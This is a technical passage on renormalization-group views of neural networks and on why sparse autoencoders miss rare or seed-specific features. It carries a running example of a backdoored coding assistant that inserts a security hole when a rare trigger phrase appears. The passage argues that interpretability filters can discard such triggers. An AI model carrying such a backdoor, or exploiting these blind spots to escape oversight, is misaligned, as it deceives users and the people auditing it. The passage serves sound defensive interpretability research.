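Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argued in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that renormalization has little to do with unsupervised learning (learning from unlabeled data). Their definition requires an RG step to produce an energy function with the same form as the original but different parameters, and RBM training need not do this. They make an exception for MERA, a method from quantum physics, because the special structure of its network allows its solutions to be interpreted as an RG flow.

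They also gave a counterexample to the idea that matching free energies is enough to match the data. Take any system with energy *H*(**x**), add a second set of variables **x**′, and give the pair the joint energy

$$H(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = H(\mathbf{x}) + H(\mathbf{x}') + A(\mathbf{x}) + \ln \tilde{Z}$$

Here *A* is any non-constant function, and *Z̃* is the sum of *e*^(−*H*(**x**)−*A*(**x**)) over all **x**. The joint system has the same free energy as the original, but **x** has a different distribution.

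For example, suppose a single spin **x** points up or down with equal probability, so that *H* = 0 and *Z* = 2. If *A* is chosen so that *e*^(−*A*) is nine times larger for up than for down, the joint system's normalizing sum is still 2, but **x** now points up 90% of the time. The new variable **x**′ is an independent copy of the original spin, so its average magnetization is exactly right, but it contains no information about which way **x** points.

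Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they agreed about free energy and had "never claimed otherwise". Kadanoff and his co-authors had made a similar point in 1976. Schwab and Mehta said that their mapping relied on a stricter "trace condition", that τ(**v**) equals 1 for every **v**, and that the counterexample violates it. In the single-spin case, τ is 1.8 for up and 0.2 for down. They attributed the misunderstanding partly to a typo in their 2014 paper, a two-way arrow that made the trace condition and equal free energies look equivalent. The trace condition implies equal free energies, but not the reverse.

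Averaging τ(**v**) over the data distribution gives *Z*_E/*Z*, so the free energies match whenever this average is 1, even if individual values are not. In the single-spin example, the values 1.8 and 0.2 average to exactly 1.

Lin and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that this definition of exact RG was stricter than the usual one, and that Kadanoff's procedure still minimises the mismatch in free energy rather than the violation of the trace condition. They also argued that satisfying the trace condition was not enough to make something renormalization, since any two systems that do not interact satisfy it.

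Schwab and Mehta are right that the counterexample does not refute their algebra. The cat-and-dog objection is also weaker against RBMs than it first appears, because an RBM can produce correlations between its visible units only through its hidden units. If it matches correlated data exactly, its hidden units must carry some information about the visible ones. This defence fails for general Boltzmann machines, which can connect visible units directly, and the 2014 paper extended the mapping to those too.

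Lin and colleagues argue more convincingly that this is not renormalization. Renormalization starts from a choice of observable, and unlabelled data do not include one. They concluded that renormalization is closer to supervised learning, in which someone supplies the target. Mehta and Schwab had themselves observed that in a task such as classification, what is relevant depends on the problem.

### What the training objective does to rare cases

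Since an RBM rarely satisfies the trace condition exactly, its treatment of rare inputs depends on which errors its training penalises. The standard objective is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,q) = \sum_{\mathbf{v}} P(\mathbf{v}) \ln \frac{P(\mathbf{v})}{q(\mathbf{v})}$$

Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Suppose an input has a true probability of one in a million and the model rates it at one in a billion. Its term in the sum is

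$$10^{-6} \times \ln(1000) \approx 7 \times 10^{-6} \text{ nats}$$

As a result, the model's other probabilities are slightly too high, which lowers the total divergence to about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The divergence would be about the same if the model put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 50.2%. The difference in free energy is smaller, at about 10⁻⁶. But the trace condition fails badly for this input, since τ is about 0.001 when it should be 1.

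The divergence becomes infinite if the model gives a possible input zero probability, but otherwise it grows only with the logarithm of the error. The model would have to underestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million input by a factor of *e*^1,000,000 to add one nat to the divergence.

Limited data make the problem worse. Mehta and Schwab report 20,000 training samples in their main text and 40,000 in their appendix. An input with a probability of one in a million would have only a 2% chance of appearing among 20,000 samples, or 4% among 40,000. If it did not appear, training would provide no direct evidence that it existed.

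Language models also usually train on an average of log-probabilities, so a rare pattern contributes little to that average. Training therefore only weakly favors preserving the rare pattern when it competes with common ones for capacity, but a network with capacity to spare can learn both.

### Later tests on magnets

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2018) designed a method that does specify what to preserve. They divided a simulated system into a small patch, a buffer zone around it and the more distant surroundings. They then trained a network to summarise the patch with a few coarse variables that had as much mutual information as possible with the surroundings, which means that knowing these variables reduced uncertainty about the distant spins as much as possible. The buffer excludes purely short-range correlations. Their method produced an RG flow for the Ising model and recovered one of its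 critical exponents. According to *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020), they showed that RG and deep learning are strongly associated but that most of the practical methods needed to get good results from this association were not readily available.

Their objective does specify what is relevant, but it still favours common features over rare ones. A variable cannot share more information with its surroundings than it contains. A yes-or-no variable that is "yes" one time in a million contains only about 0.00002 bits, while one that is evenly split contains a full bit. If the method can keep only one coarse variable, it will nearly always keep a common pattern over a rare one, even if the rare one completely determines what happens nearby. This is usually the right choice for a physicist studying the average behaviour of a magnet.

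Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) tested whether ordinary RBMs behave as RG predicts. They trained an RBM on Ising configurations from a range of temperatures, then repeatedly passed configurations from its visible units to its hidden units and back. The temperature of the configurations drifted towards the critical value. An RG flow moves away from the critical temperature, because the distance from it is a relevant parameter. This result counts against the idea that RBMs naturally follow an RG flow, but it doesn't directly test Mehta and Schwab's mapping, which involves moving up a stack of RBMs rather than back and forth through one.

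*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) compared one layer of a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) with one renormalization group (RG) step, using block-spin averaging, in which each coarse variable is the average of four spins in a 2 × 2 block. The correlations between the RBM's visible and hidden units showed some of the patterns expected from RG, but also important differences.

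Researchers can also build a network specifically to renormalize. *Neural Network Renormalization Group* (2018) used a reversible, hierarchical network to find independent collective variables of the Ising model. Because the network is reversible, the transformation itself loses no information, and the physicist can decide afterwards which variables to ignore. But this network's success is not evidence that ordinary training produces a similar one.

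### RG theories of wide networks

In more recent work, physicists apply RG to a mathematical theory of what trained networks output, rather than looking for renormalization inside a network's layers.

*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel, 2024) studies networks with infinitely wide layers. Before training, when the weights are random, the outputs of such a network form a Gaussian process, meaning that they follow a joint normal distribution on any set of inputs. The covariance breaks up into modes, which are independent patterns across the inputs. The eigenvalue λ_k of mode *k* measures how strongly the untrained network tends to produce that pattern.

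After training on *P* examples, in the simplest approximation, the network reproduces a fraction of each mode of the target function:

$$\text{fraction learned} = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \sigma^2/P}$$

Here σ² is the ridge parameter, which sets how much disagreement with the training data the network tolerates. The network learns modes with eigenvalues well above σ²/*P* almost completely and barely learns those well below it. Jefferson and colleagues remove the unlearnable modes a few at a time and calculate their effect on the rest. If the modes are Gaussian, the effect is simple:

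$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \sigma^2 + \sum_{\text{removed}} \lambda_k$$

The removed modes act like extra noise in the training data. The procedure stops when it reaches the first learnable mode.

Suppose the trigger feature in the running example has a mode to itself, with strength *a* on the share *p* of inputs that contain the phrase and zero elsewhere. Its eigenvalue is then *a*²*p*, and the fraction learned depends on *pP*, the number of training examples that contain the phrase. If σ²/*a*² is 100, a network that sees 100 such examples learns half of the mode, and one that sees 10,000 learns 99% of it. In this theory, rarity stops a network from learning a feature only if it leaves too few examples, regardless of the total number of inputs.

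The formula for the removed modes is less reliable for rare features. Under the formula, removing the trigger mode would raise σ² by *a*²*p*, as if the removal caused a tiny error on every input. The error is actually zero on almost all inputs and large on a few. A feature that is active one time in a million, scaled to a variance of 1, has the value 1,000 when active, and its average fourth power is about a million, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable. Jefferson and colleagues treat departures from the Gaussian case as small corrections and exclude heavy-tailed distributions, so their approximation does not cover features like this one. Even the small corrections can make the ridge parameter vary from input to input, so the effect of the removed modes can be concentrated on particular inputs.

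Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, added the rescaling step that this treatment lacks, which allowed them to classify changes to the theory as relevant or irrelevant. They assume that the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, λ_k ∝ *k*^(−1−α), as they do for many real datasets. The last learnable mode is then roughly

$$k_P = \left(\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

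In one of their simulations, α was 0.2, σ² was about 3.98 and there were 1,000 training examples, so the formula gives about 100 learnable modes.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues also considered an interaction between modes, which can arise because real networks have finite width. In ordinary RG, a single exponent would determine whether such a term grew. Here the modes are discrete and, unlike in a typical physical system, the interaction does not conserve momentum, so different contributions grow at different rates. They therefore replaced the exponent with a range, which they call a scaling interval. For α = 0.2 and a target function whose squared components fall off as *k*^(−2.2), the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4. Every contribution grows, so the interaction is relevant. Its effect on the network's average error nevertheless shrinks as the dataset grows, because the RG procedure has fewer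 unlearnable modes to remove and stops earlier. Two networks that differ only in the strength of this interaction therefore become more alike with more data, which is a form of universality. However, the remaining differences shrink slowly and could still be significant for any realistic dataset.

In the most direct test, the physicists simulated a system with 1,000 training examples, then halved the number. With all other settings unchanged, the errors increased. When they used their RG equations to adjust the ridge parameter and the interaction strength, the two systems' average errors on their shared modes matched. This match is better quantitative evidence for an RG description than the blocks in the 2014 experiment. However, the theory assumes strong regularization, averages over possible datasets, and cannot distinguish training error from test error.

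### What is the cutoff, and what justifies it?

Physicists want to know what would play the role of scale when RG is applied to a neural network. In a magnet, distance plays that role. Jefferson and colleagues list the notion of scale first among their criteria for choosing an RG procedure, because it determines which quantities the procedure removes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues say that machine learning lacks a precise notion of scale, "let alone a canonical" one.

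Existing proposals give different answers, and some disagree about which end of the procedure is the detailed one. Jefferson and colleagues describe a line of work that treats Bayesian inference as renormalization in reverse, so that coarse-graining means removing data. In this view, the true function is the detailed description, an untrained random network is the coarse one, and the modes that survive are the hardest to learn.

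| Approach | Detailed description | What survives | What sets the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Schwab | Distribution of the data | States of the hidden units | Layer sizes, which the experimenter chooses |
| Mutual-information method | Spins in a patch | Variables that best predict distant spins | Buffer width and number of coarse variables |
| Bayesian inference as RG | The function behind the data | The least learnable modes | How much data is taken away |
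| Jefferson and colleagues | Outputs of trained networks | Learnable modes | Amount of data and ridge parameter |

The learnability threshold has the best justification of these, because it follows from the training setup. It is a concrete example of what Greenspan and colleagues call an implicit cutoff, the finest structure that a network learned. But the cutoff is gradual, since a network learns half of a mode at the threshold and 9% of a mode whose eigenvalue is ten times smaller. A power-law spectrum also has no gap to mark a natural stopping point. In the simulation with about 100 learnable modes, the eigenvalues on either side of the threshold differ by only about 1%. Choosing a cutoff there is reasonable for predicting average error, but it does not by itself separate scales. Separating scales would require a limit on how much the removed details could change a chosen behaviour.

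Nobody has derived a comparable threshold for the internal features of a large language model. An analyst therefore picks a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size without one, much as Mehta and Schwab picked layers of 400, 100 and 25 spins.

### What the correspondence would imply about discarded features

Suppose that networks do renormalize, and that each layer discards whatever is irrelevant to the task. Later layers cannot recover the lost information, because processing activations cannot add information about the input. This principle is the data processing inequality, which Lin and colleagues use in their account of how networks distil information. An analyst explaining the network's output could therefore ignore anything that a complete layer had lost.

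This would not justify discarding anything that the network has kept. The sabotaging coding assistant can insert a security hole in response to the odd phrase only if some signal of the phrase reaches its output, so the network's own coarse-graining has not removed that signal, however rare the phrase is. A sparse autoencoder or a truncated PCA then discards some of the information that the network kept, based on reconstruction error or variance.

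The two cutoffs may also diverge as networks grow. In the theory of wide networks, the threshold σ²/*P* falls as the dataset gets larger, so a network trained on 100 times as much data can learn features that are 100 times rarer. An analyst who keeps 99% of the variance for both networks could miss all the newly learned features, because they may be rare enough to fall within the discarded 1%.

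## Do networks trained separately share their rare features?

An analyst who has to decide which features of a network to keep could compare it with other networks. If the universality hypothesis is right, networks trained separately learn the same features, so researchers could catalogue the features once and use the catalogue for many models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) called this possible catalogue a "periodic table" of neural circuits, a phrase from earlier work. They also argued that researchers should prioritize what models have in common, because it is likely to be more fundamental.

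The same reasoning is risky when used to filter features. Suppose someone has tampered with a single coding assistant so that it responds to the odd phrase in the running example. No other model has the trigger feature, so an analyst who trusts only features found in several models will discard it.

### One catalogue for several models

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE with 32,768 latents that works for several language models, using adapters to translate each model's activations into a common format. The SAE activates 32 latents at a time, and about 24 of them are the same when two models process the same text. This was true of the four models that supplied the training data and of a fifth, OLMo, that did not.

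*SharedSAE* (2026), which also uses one dictionary for four models, has more direct evidence about rare features. It lists latents that are active on only 20 to 99 of 100,000 test tokens and have their 15 strongest activations at the same places in the text for all four models. Two of them respond to the word "United". Networks can therefore share features that are active on less than one token in a thousand. But the list includes only latents selected because they matched, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of rare latents are shared. The trigger feature is also 200 times rarer than the rarest latent that could appear on the list.

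A dictionary trained on several models is less likely to learn features that only one of them has. If a trigger feature is active on one token in a million in one of four models and absent from the others, it is active on only one token in four million when each model supplies a quarter of the training data. A latent for it would then reduce the average error by only a quarter as much as it would in a dictionary trained on that model alone.

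### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which set their starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they found with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was more than 0.5, and 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was higher in GPT-2 small, at about 4%.

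Universal neurons, which recur across separately trained networks, tended to be active less often than other neurons in the same layer. They were usually quiet and occasionally very active, as we would expect if each responded to one specific thing, such as a particular letter or medical text.

Two neurons can correlate almost perfectly and still differ in rare cases, though. Suppose a neuron behaves exactly like its counterpart in another model, except that its activation is ten standard deviations higher on one token in a million. The correlation between the two would still be about 0.99995.

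*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five copies of GPT-2 small and found that nearly 6% of neurons were universal three quarters of the way through training. Setting the output of these neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially. Doing the same to all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, changed them very little. However, this small change was an average over all tokens, so it could hide a large change on very rare ones.

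### Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network

Even two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner (1 means identical directions, and 0 means perpendicular ones).

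For one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of the 131,000 latents were shared. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in another SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

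Frequency had a clear effect only at the extremes. The most active latents appeared in all nine SAEs and the least active in only one. In between, many unshared latents were active more often than latents found in all nine. Paulo and Belrose counted activations over ten million tokens, so a latent for the trigger feature would have been active about ten times. That would put it among the rarest latents, which had no matches.

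In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this more precisely by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. On average, the unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens and the stable ones on 0.44%.

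Rarer latents were therefore less stable, but the difference was small compared with how rare the trigger feature is. When 64 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on 0.39% of tokens, about 4,000 times as often as the trigger feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents often responded to particular strings of letters, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to grammatical constructions or groups of related words. If the trigger were an unusual string of characters, a latent for it would resemble the unstable ones.

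Barez and colleagues also say that frequent features tend to be stable across seeds, while rare ones vary substantially. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats frequency as the baseline that other predictors of stability have to beat.

The amount of training data also affects how many features SAEs share. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the full SAE, but in one Gemma model only 2% of latents closely matched between the two. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A feature active on one token in a million would occur about five times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million. But more data may not make every feature stable. When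 Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

### Are the unshared latents unimportant?

Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups of latents and measured the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's loss. Because unstable latents are less active, the researchers deleted four times as many of them as stable ones. Deleting the unstable latents still had much less effect on both measures.

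They then built an SAE that favours shared features. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard tests of interpretability. Analysts who want a reproducible description of GPT-2's usual behaviour have good reason to prefer it. But losing a trigger feature would barely affect explained variance, and none of the reported tests covers features that rare.

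Sometimes the unshared latents are the most important ones even on average. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of a GPT-2 SAE by how much deleting each one raised the loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The cause was a few very large activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Each SAE rebuilt that direction from a different set of latents. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the shared proportion of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the affected models.

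Those latents had no match because of how the SAEs were trained, not because they represented something peculiar or trivial. Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of all latents were shared, so many of the less important ones still had no match.

### Can better training or shared subspaces rescue rare features?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. With suitable training choices, they achieved an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents from different runs on a language model. But an average of 0.80 could mean that four fifths of latents match perfectly and the rest not at all. They also found that consistency depended on a feature's frequency.

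They also adapted a theorem that guarantees matching dictionaries if the data include enough different combinations of features. For their artificial test, with 16 features of which three were active at a time, the theorem's formula requires 940,800 examples. Their best SAE scored 0.97 with only 50,000, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. But each feature in that test was active in about 19% of examples, so the result provides little evidence about features that rarely occur.

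Another defence, from Gerasimov and colleagues, is that two SAEs may learn different directions within the same subspace. They found that the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable latents was a good approximation to the subspace from another. On this view, the information is present in both SAEs even though their individual latents don't match.

One experiment used 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but the latents they used for the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. Each sample combined eight features, so a typical feature appeared in 8% of samples. The features in the plane were unstable because they were crowded together, not because they were rare.

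This defence is weaker for the trigger feature. The unstable latents in GPT-2 filled the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies somewhere in their subspace hardly narrows the search. The subspace comparison also averages over each SAE's roughly 1,600 unstable latents, so a single latent accounts for only about 0.06% of the total. Two subspaces could match to within 0.1% even if only one contained the trigger direction.

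If the trigger direction lies in the shared subspace, an analyst with examples of the phrase could find it using a linear probe. Without examples, the analyst would have no way to distinguish it from the other directions there. If no SAE has learned any part of the direction, combining the SAEs' latents will not recover it.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make a related argument about concepts that vary continuously, such as age and temperature. A language model can represent such a concept along a curve, and two SAEs can divide the same curve into different but equally valid sets of latents. This probably explains some of the mismatch between seeds, but a single secret phrase is unlikely to have a continuous range of values to divide.

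### Equal averages, different rare behaviour

Networks with the same average performance can also behave differently on unusual inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

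On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words, for example by asking whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. If such sentences made up one in a thousand test items, they would change the overall score by less than 0.07 percentage points.

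The models also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that compared their weights and found that the models that used syntax and those that relied on shared words fell into separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

Researchers have since found similar differences in models trained from scratch. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models of five sizes, with five seeds for each. By the end of training, the models' predictions had become more alike on frequent tokens but less alike on infrequent ones, even though the loss on the infrequent tokens had improved. This is partly because untrained models start out alike, all making nearly uniform predictions. Larger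 models converged more overall, so the differences may shrink with scale. But the test covered only 4,662 tokens, far too few to examine anything as rare as the trigger phrase.

Some abilities appear with only some seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size could split into a group that succeeded at a task and a group that failed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains during training to the point when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs. Safety can depend on the seed too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after identical fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending only on the seed.

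### What a match does and does not justify

When a rare feature appears in several networks, it probably reflects something in their training data rather than an accident of one run, so an analyst can reasonably reuse its label. But a match is not evidence that the feature is harmless. If someone planted the trigger phrase in a dataset that several developers used, all their models might learn it, and the trigger feature would pass the filter.

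Greenspan and colleagues say it is an open question how much universality classes, which are groups of systems with the same large-scale behaviour, constrain what a model does. The BERT results suggest that similar average behaviour constrains rare behaviour very little.

A missing match is harder to interpret. The other network may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed the feature or represented it using different directions. Only the first is a difference between the networks, and it matters most when a model has been tampered with. An analyst who discards every unmatched latent as noise would lose the evidence of tampering.

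The analyst could instead focus on the unmatched latents, but there would be far too many to inspect individually. In the Llama experiment, about 92,000 latents had no match in a second SAE trained on the same model. When comparing a tampered model with a clean one, the analyst would have to find the trigger feature among at least that many unmatched latents.

Training more SAEs helps only if the analyst keeps latents that appear in only a few of them. Suppose each SAE has a 5% chance of learning a latent for the trigger feature. A rule that keeps only latents found in 95% of SAEs would almost certainly discard that latent. If the analyst instead kept every latent from 96 SAEs, there would be about a 99% chance of including it.

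## Why do sparse autoencoders miss rare features?

An analyst can keep the trigger feature only if some SAE has learned a latent for it. Training favours the latents that lower the loss most, so we can estimate how likely an SAE is to learn a rare feature from how much that feature's latent would lower the loss and which other latents it competes with.

### What a latent is worth

Omitting a feature that is active with strength *a* on a share *p* of tokens adds *pa*² to the average error, as we saw earlier, if no other latent covers its direction. A latent that matches the feature exactly removes this error but adds a sparsity penalty of λ*a* each time it is active. Averaged over all tokens, the latent lowers the loss by

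$$p\,(a^2 - \lambda a) = p\,a\,(a-\lambda)$$

The SAE can reduce the loss slightly more by making the latent a little too weak. If the latent has strength *f*, the loss on those tokens is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. The gain is then *p*(*a* − λ/2)². When *a* is 1 and λ is 0.1, this is 0.9025*p* instead of 0.9*p*, so the simpler formula is close enough.

Because *p* affects the size of the gain but not its sign, the penalty can rule out a feature for being too weak but never for being too rare. Rarity doesn't rule out a feature in many newer SAEs either. These limit the number of latents active on each token instead of applying a penalty, so a latent for a rare feature displaces another latent only on the few tokens where the feature occurs.

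Rarity matters when there are too few latents to represent every feature, because the latents go to the features with the largest gains. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out the case in which every feature has a strength of 1. The gain from representing a feature with frequency *p* is then *p*(1 − λ), so an SAE with *N* latents does best by representing the *N* most frequent features. A rare feature can compensate by being stronger, but if we ignore the penalty, a feature a thousand times rarer has to be about 32 times stronger to give the same gain.

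### How far a dictionary reaches

Suppose a feature's frequency is 0.1 divided by its rank, so that the most common feature is active on 10% of tokens and the next on 5%. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. If all features are equally strong, a dictionary of 16,384 latents covers features as rare as one in about 164,000 tokens, and a dictionary of 34 million latents covers features as rare as one in about 340 million. The trigger feature, which is active on one token in a million, would rank 100,000th, so the smaller dictionary would miss it and the larger one would include it.

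Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency relates to whether an SAE has a latent for it, using SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data, and checked whether each SAE had a latent for the concept. They also counted dead latents, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

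| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Latents in use | Rarest feature in the simple model | Frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 42 million | About 1 in 3 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 340 million | About 1 in 12 million |

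The trend matches the simple model. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of being found was always slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use, and it was similar for all four categories. If the pattern continues, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion latents in use.

But the model predicts that each dictionary captures rarer features than it actually does. For the largest SAE, the measured frequency threshold is about 28 times the predicted one. Dead latents account for a factor of nearly three, and the rest comes from the assumed figure of 0.1, which is only illustrative. The real threshold is also gradual. Some concepts below it have a latent and some above it don't, as we would expect if features differ in strength.

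Claude clearly knew some of the missing concepts. It could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They may have overlooked a few, because they checked only the five most active latents for each name. Even so, they thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

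Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary also represent more specific versions of concepts the smaller one already covered, which researchers call feature splitting. The 1-million-latent SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million-latent SAE had two, and the 34-million-latent SAE had eleven. Other latents in the larger SAEs were for new concepts, including a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

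Splitting can take latents away from rare features, because a latent for a special case of a common feature may reduce the loss more than a latent for a rare feature. Suppose a special case occurs on one token in 10,000, and the general latent leaves an error of length 0.2 each time. Ignoring the penalty, a latent that removes this error lowers the average loss by 0.0001 × 0.2², or four millionths. A latent for a trigger feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in a million lowers it by only one millionth.

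### Dead latents and slow learning

The largest SAE had 34 million latents, about eight times as many as the SAE with 4 million, but only about four times as many in use. Some 22 million of its latents never activated in the test sample, even though Claude had features that no latent represented.

Latents can get stuck in this state because training adjusts a latent according to its effect on the loss, and a latent that is never active has no effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says latents that stop firing "receive little opportunity to learn". Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of these latents.

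A few of the latents counted as dead may just be very rare. A latent that activates on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of that size. The chance is 99% for a latent that activates once in a billion tokens. A latent for the trigger feature would activate about ten times on average in the sample, so the researchers would almost certainly have counted it as alive.

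Even a working latent learns slowly if its feature is rare. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, analysed an isolated feature that is active with probability *p*. Training averages its adjustments over all inputs, and only inputs that contain the feature contribute, so the average adjustment to the latent's direction is proportional to *p*. With ordinary gradient descent, the remaining error in that direction after training time *t* is roughly

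$$\text{error}(t) = \text{error}(0)\; e^{-\eta p t}$$

where η is the learning rate. A feature that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to learn equally well.

If frequency is inversely proportional to rank across 16,384 features, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Most SAEs use Adam, an optimizer that enlarges consistently small adjustments. In a simplified calculation, Vafaii and colleagues found that Adam narrows the gap, but the slowest direction still takes at least 128 times as long as the fastest.

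They then tested SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 features and gave each SAE as many latents, so a shortage of latents could not explain failures. Standard SAEs were worse at detecting the rarest quarter of the features than a new method that corrects for frequency during training. This is evidence that SAEs miss rare features because of how they are trained, as well as because of their limited size. But the new method also calculates the latents' strengths differently, so the frequency correction may not explain the whole difference.

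Slow learning is easy to overlook because reconstruction error is an average. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction stops improving long before separate training runs agree on the features. An analyst who ends training when the error levels off may therefore stop before the latents for rare features are well learned.

### Concepts that use up many latents

The simple model gives each feature one latent and assumes that extra latents would not help. That assumption fails for feature manifolds, which are continuous concepts that a network represents along a curve or surface. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen. Each latent covered a shorter arc, so fewer had to be active at a time.

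A common manifold could therefore take latents that would otherwise go to rare features. Suppose that a manifold is active on 10% of tokens and that *n* latents reduce its loss to *n*^(−β). Adding one more latent lowers the average loss by about

$$0.1 \times \beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)}$$

Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions. At that value, it would be worthwhile to assign about 3,300 latents to the manifold before assigning any to the trigger feature.

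The effect on a whole dictionary depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall. If they fall as rank^(−(1+α)) and every feature is a manifold with the same β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, *N*, when α is smaller than β, but only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)) when α is larger. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

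It isn't clear that this happens in real SAEs. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, Michaud and colleagues found that the latents' activation frequencies fell with rank as a power law, with an exponent of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another. They took this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1 + α), so these measurements seem to imply a negative α. The problem would not arise if α were negative, or under the 0.1/rank rule, where α is zero. They also caution that latents may not be active as often as the features they are meant to represent.

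The best evidence against the problem comes from more realistic manifolds. Every point on the spheres that absorbed thousands of latents was the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, as it would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They also searched Gemma Scope SAEs for large groups of latents pointing in almost the same direction, which would suggest that a manifold had absorbed them, and found few.

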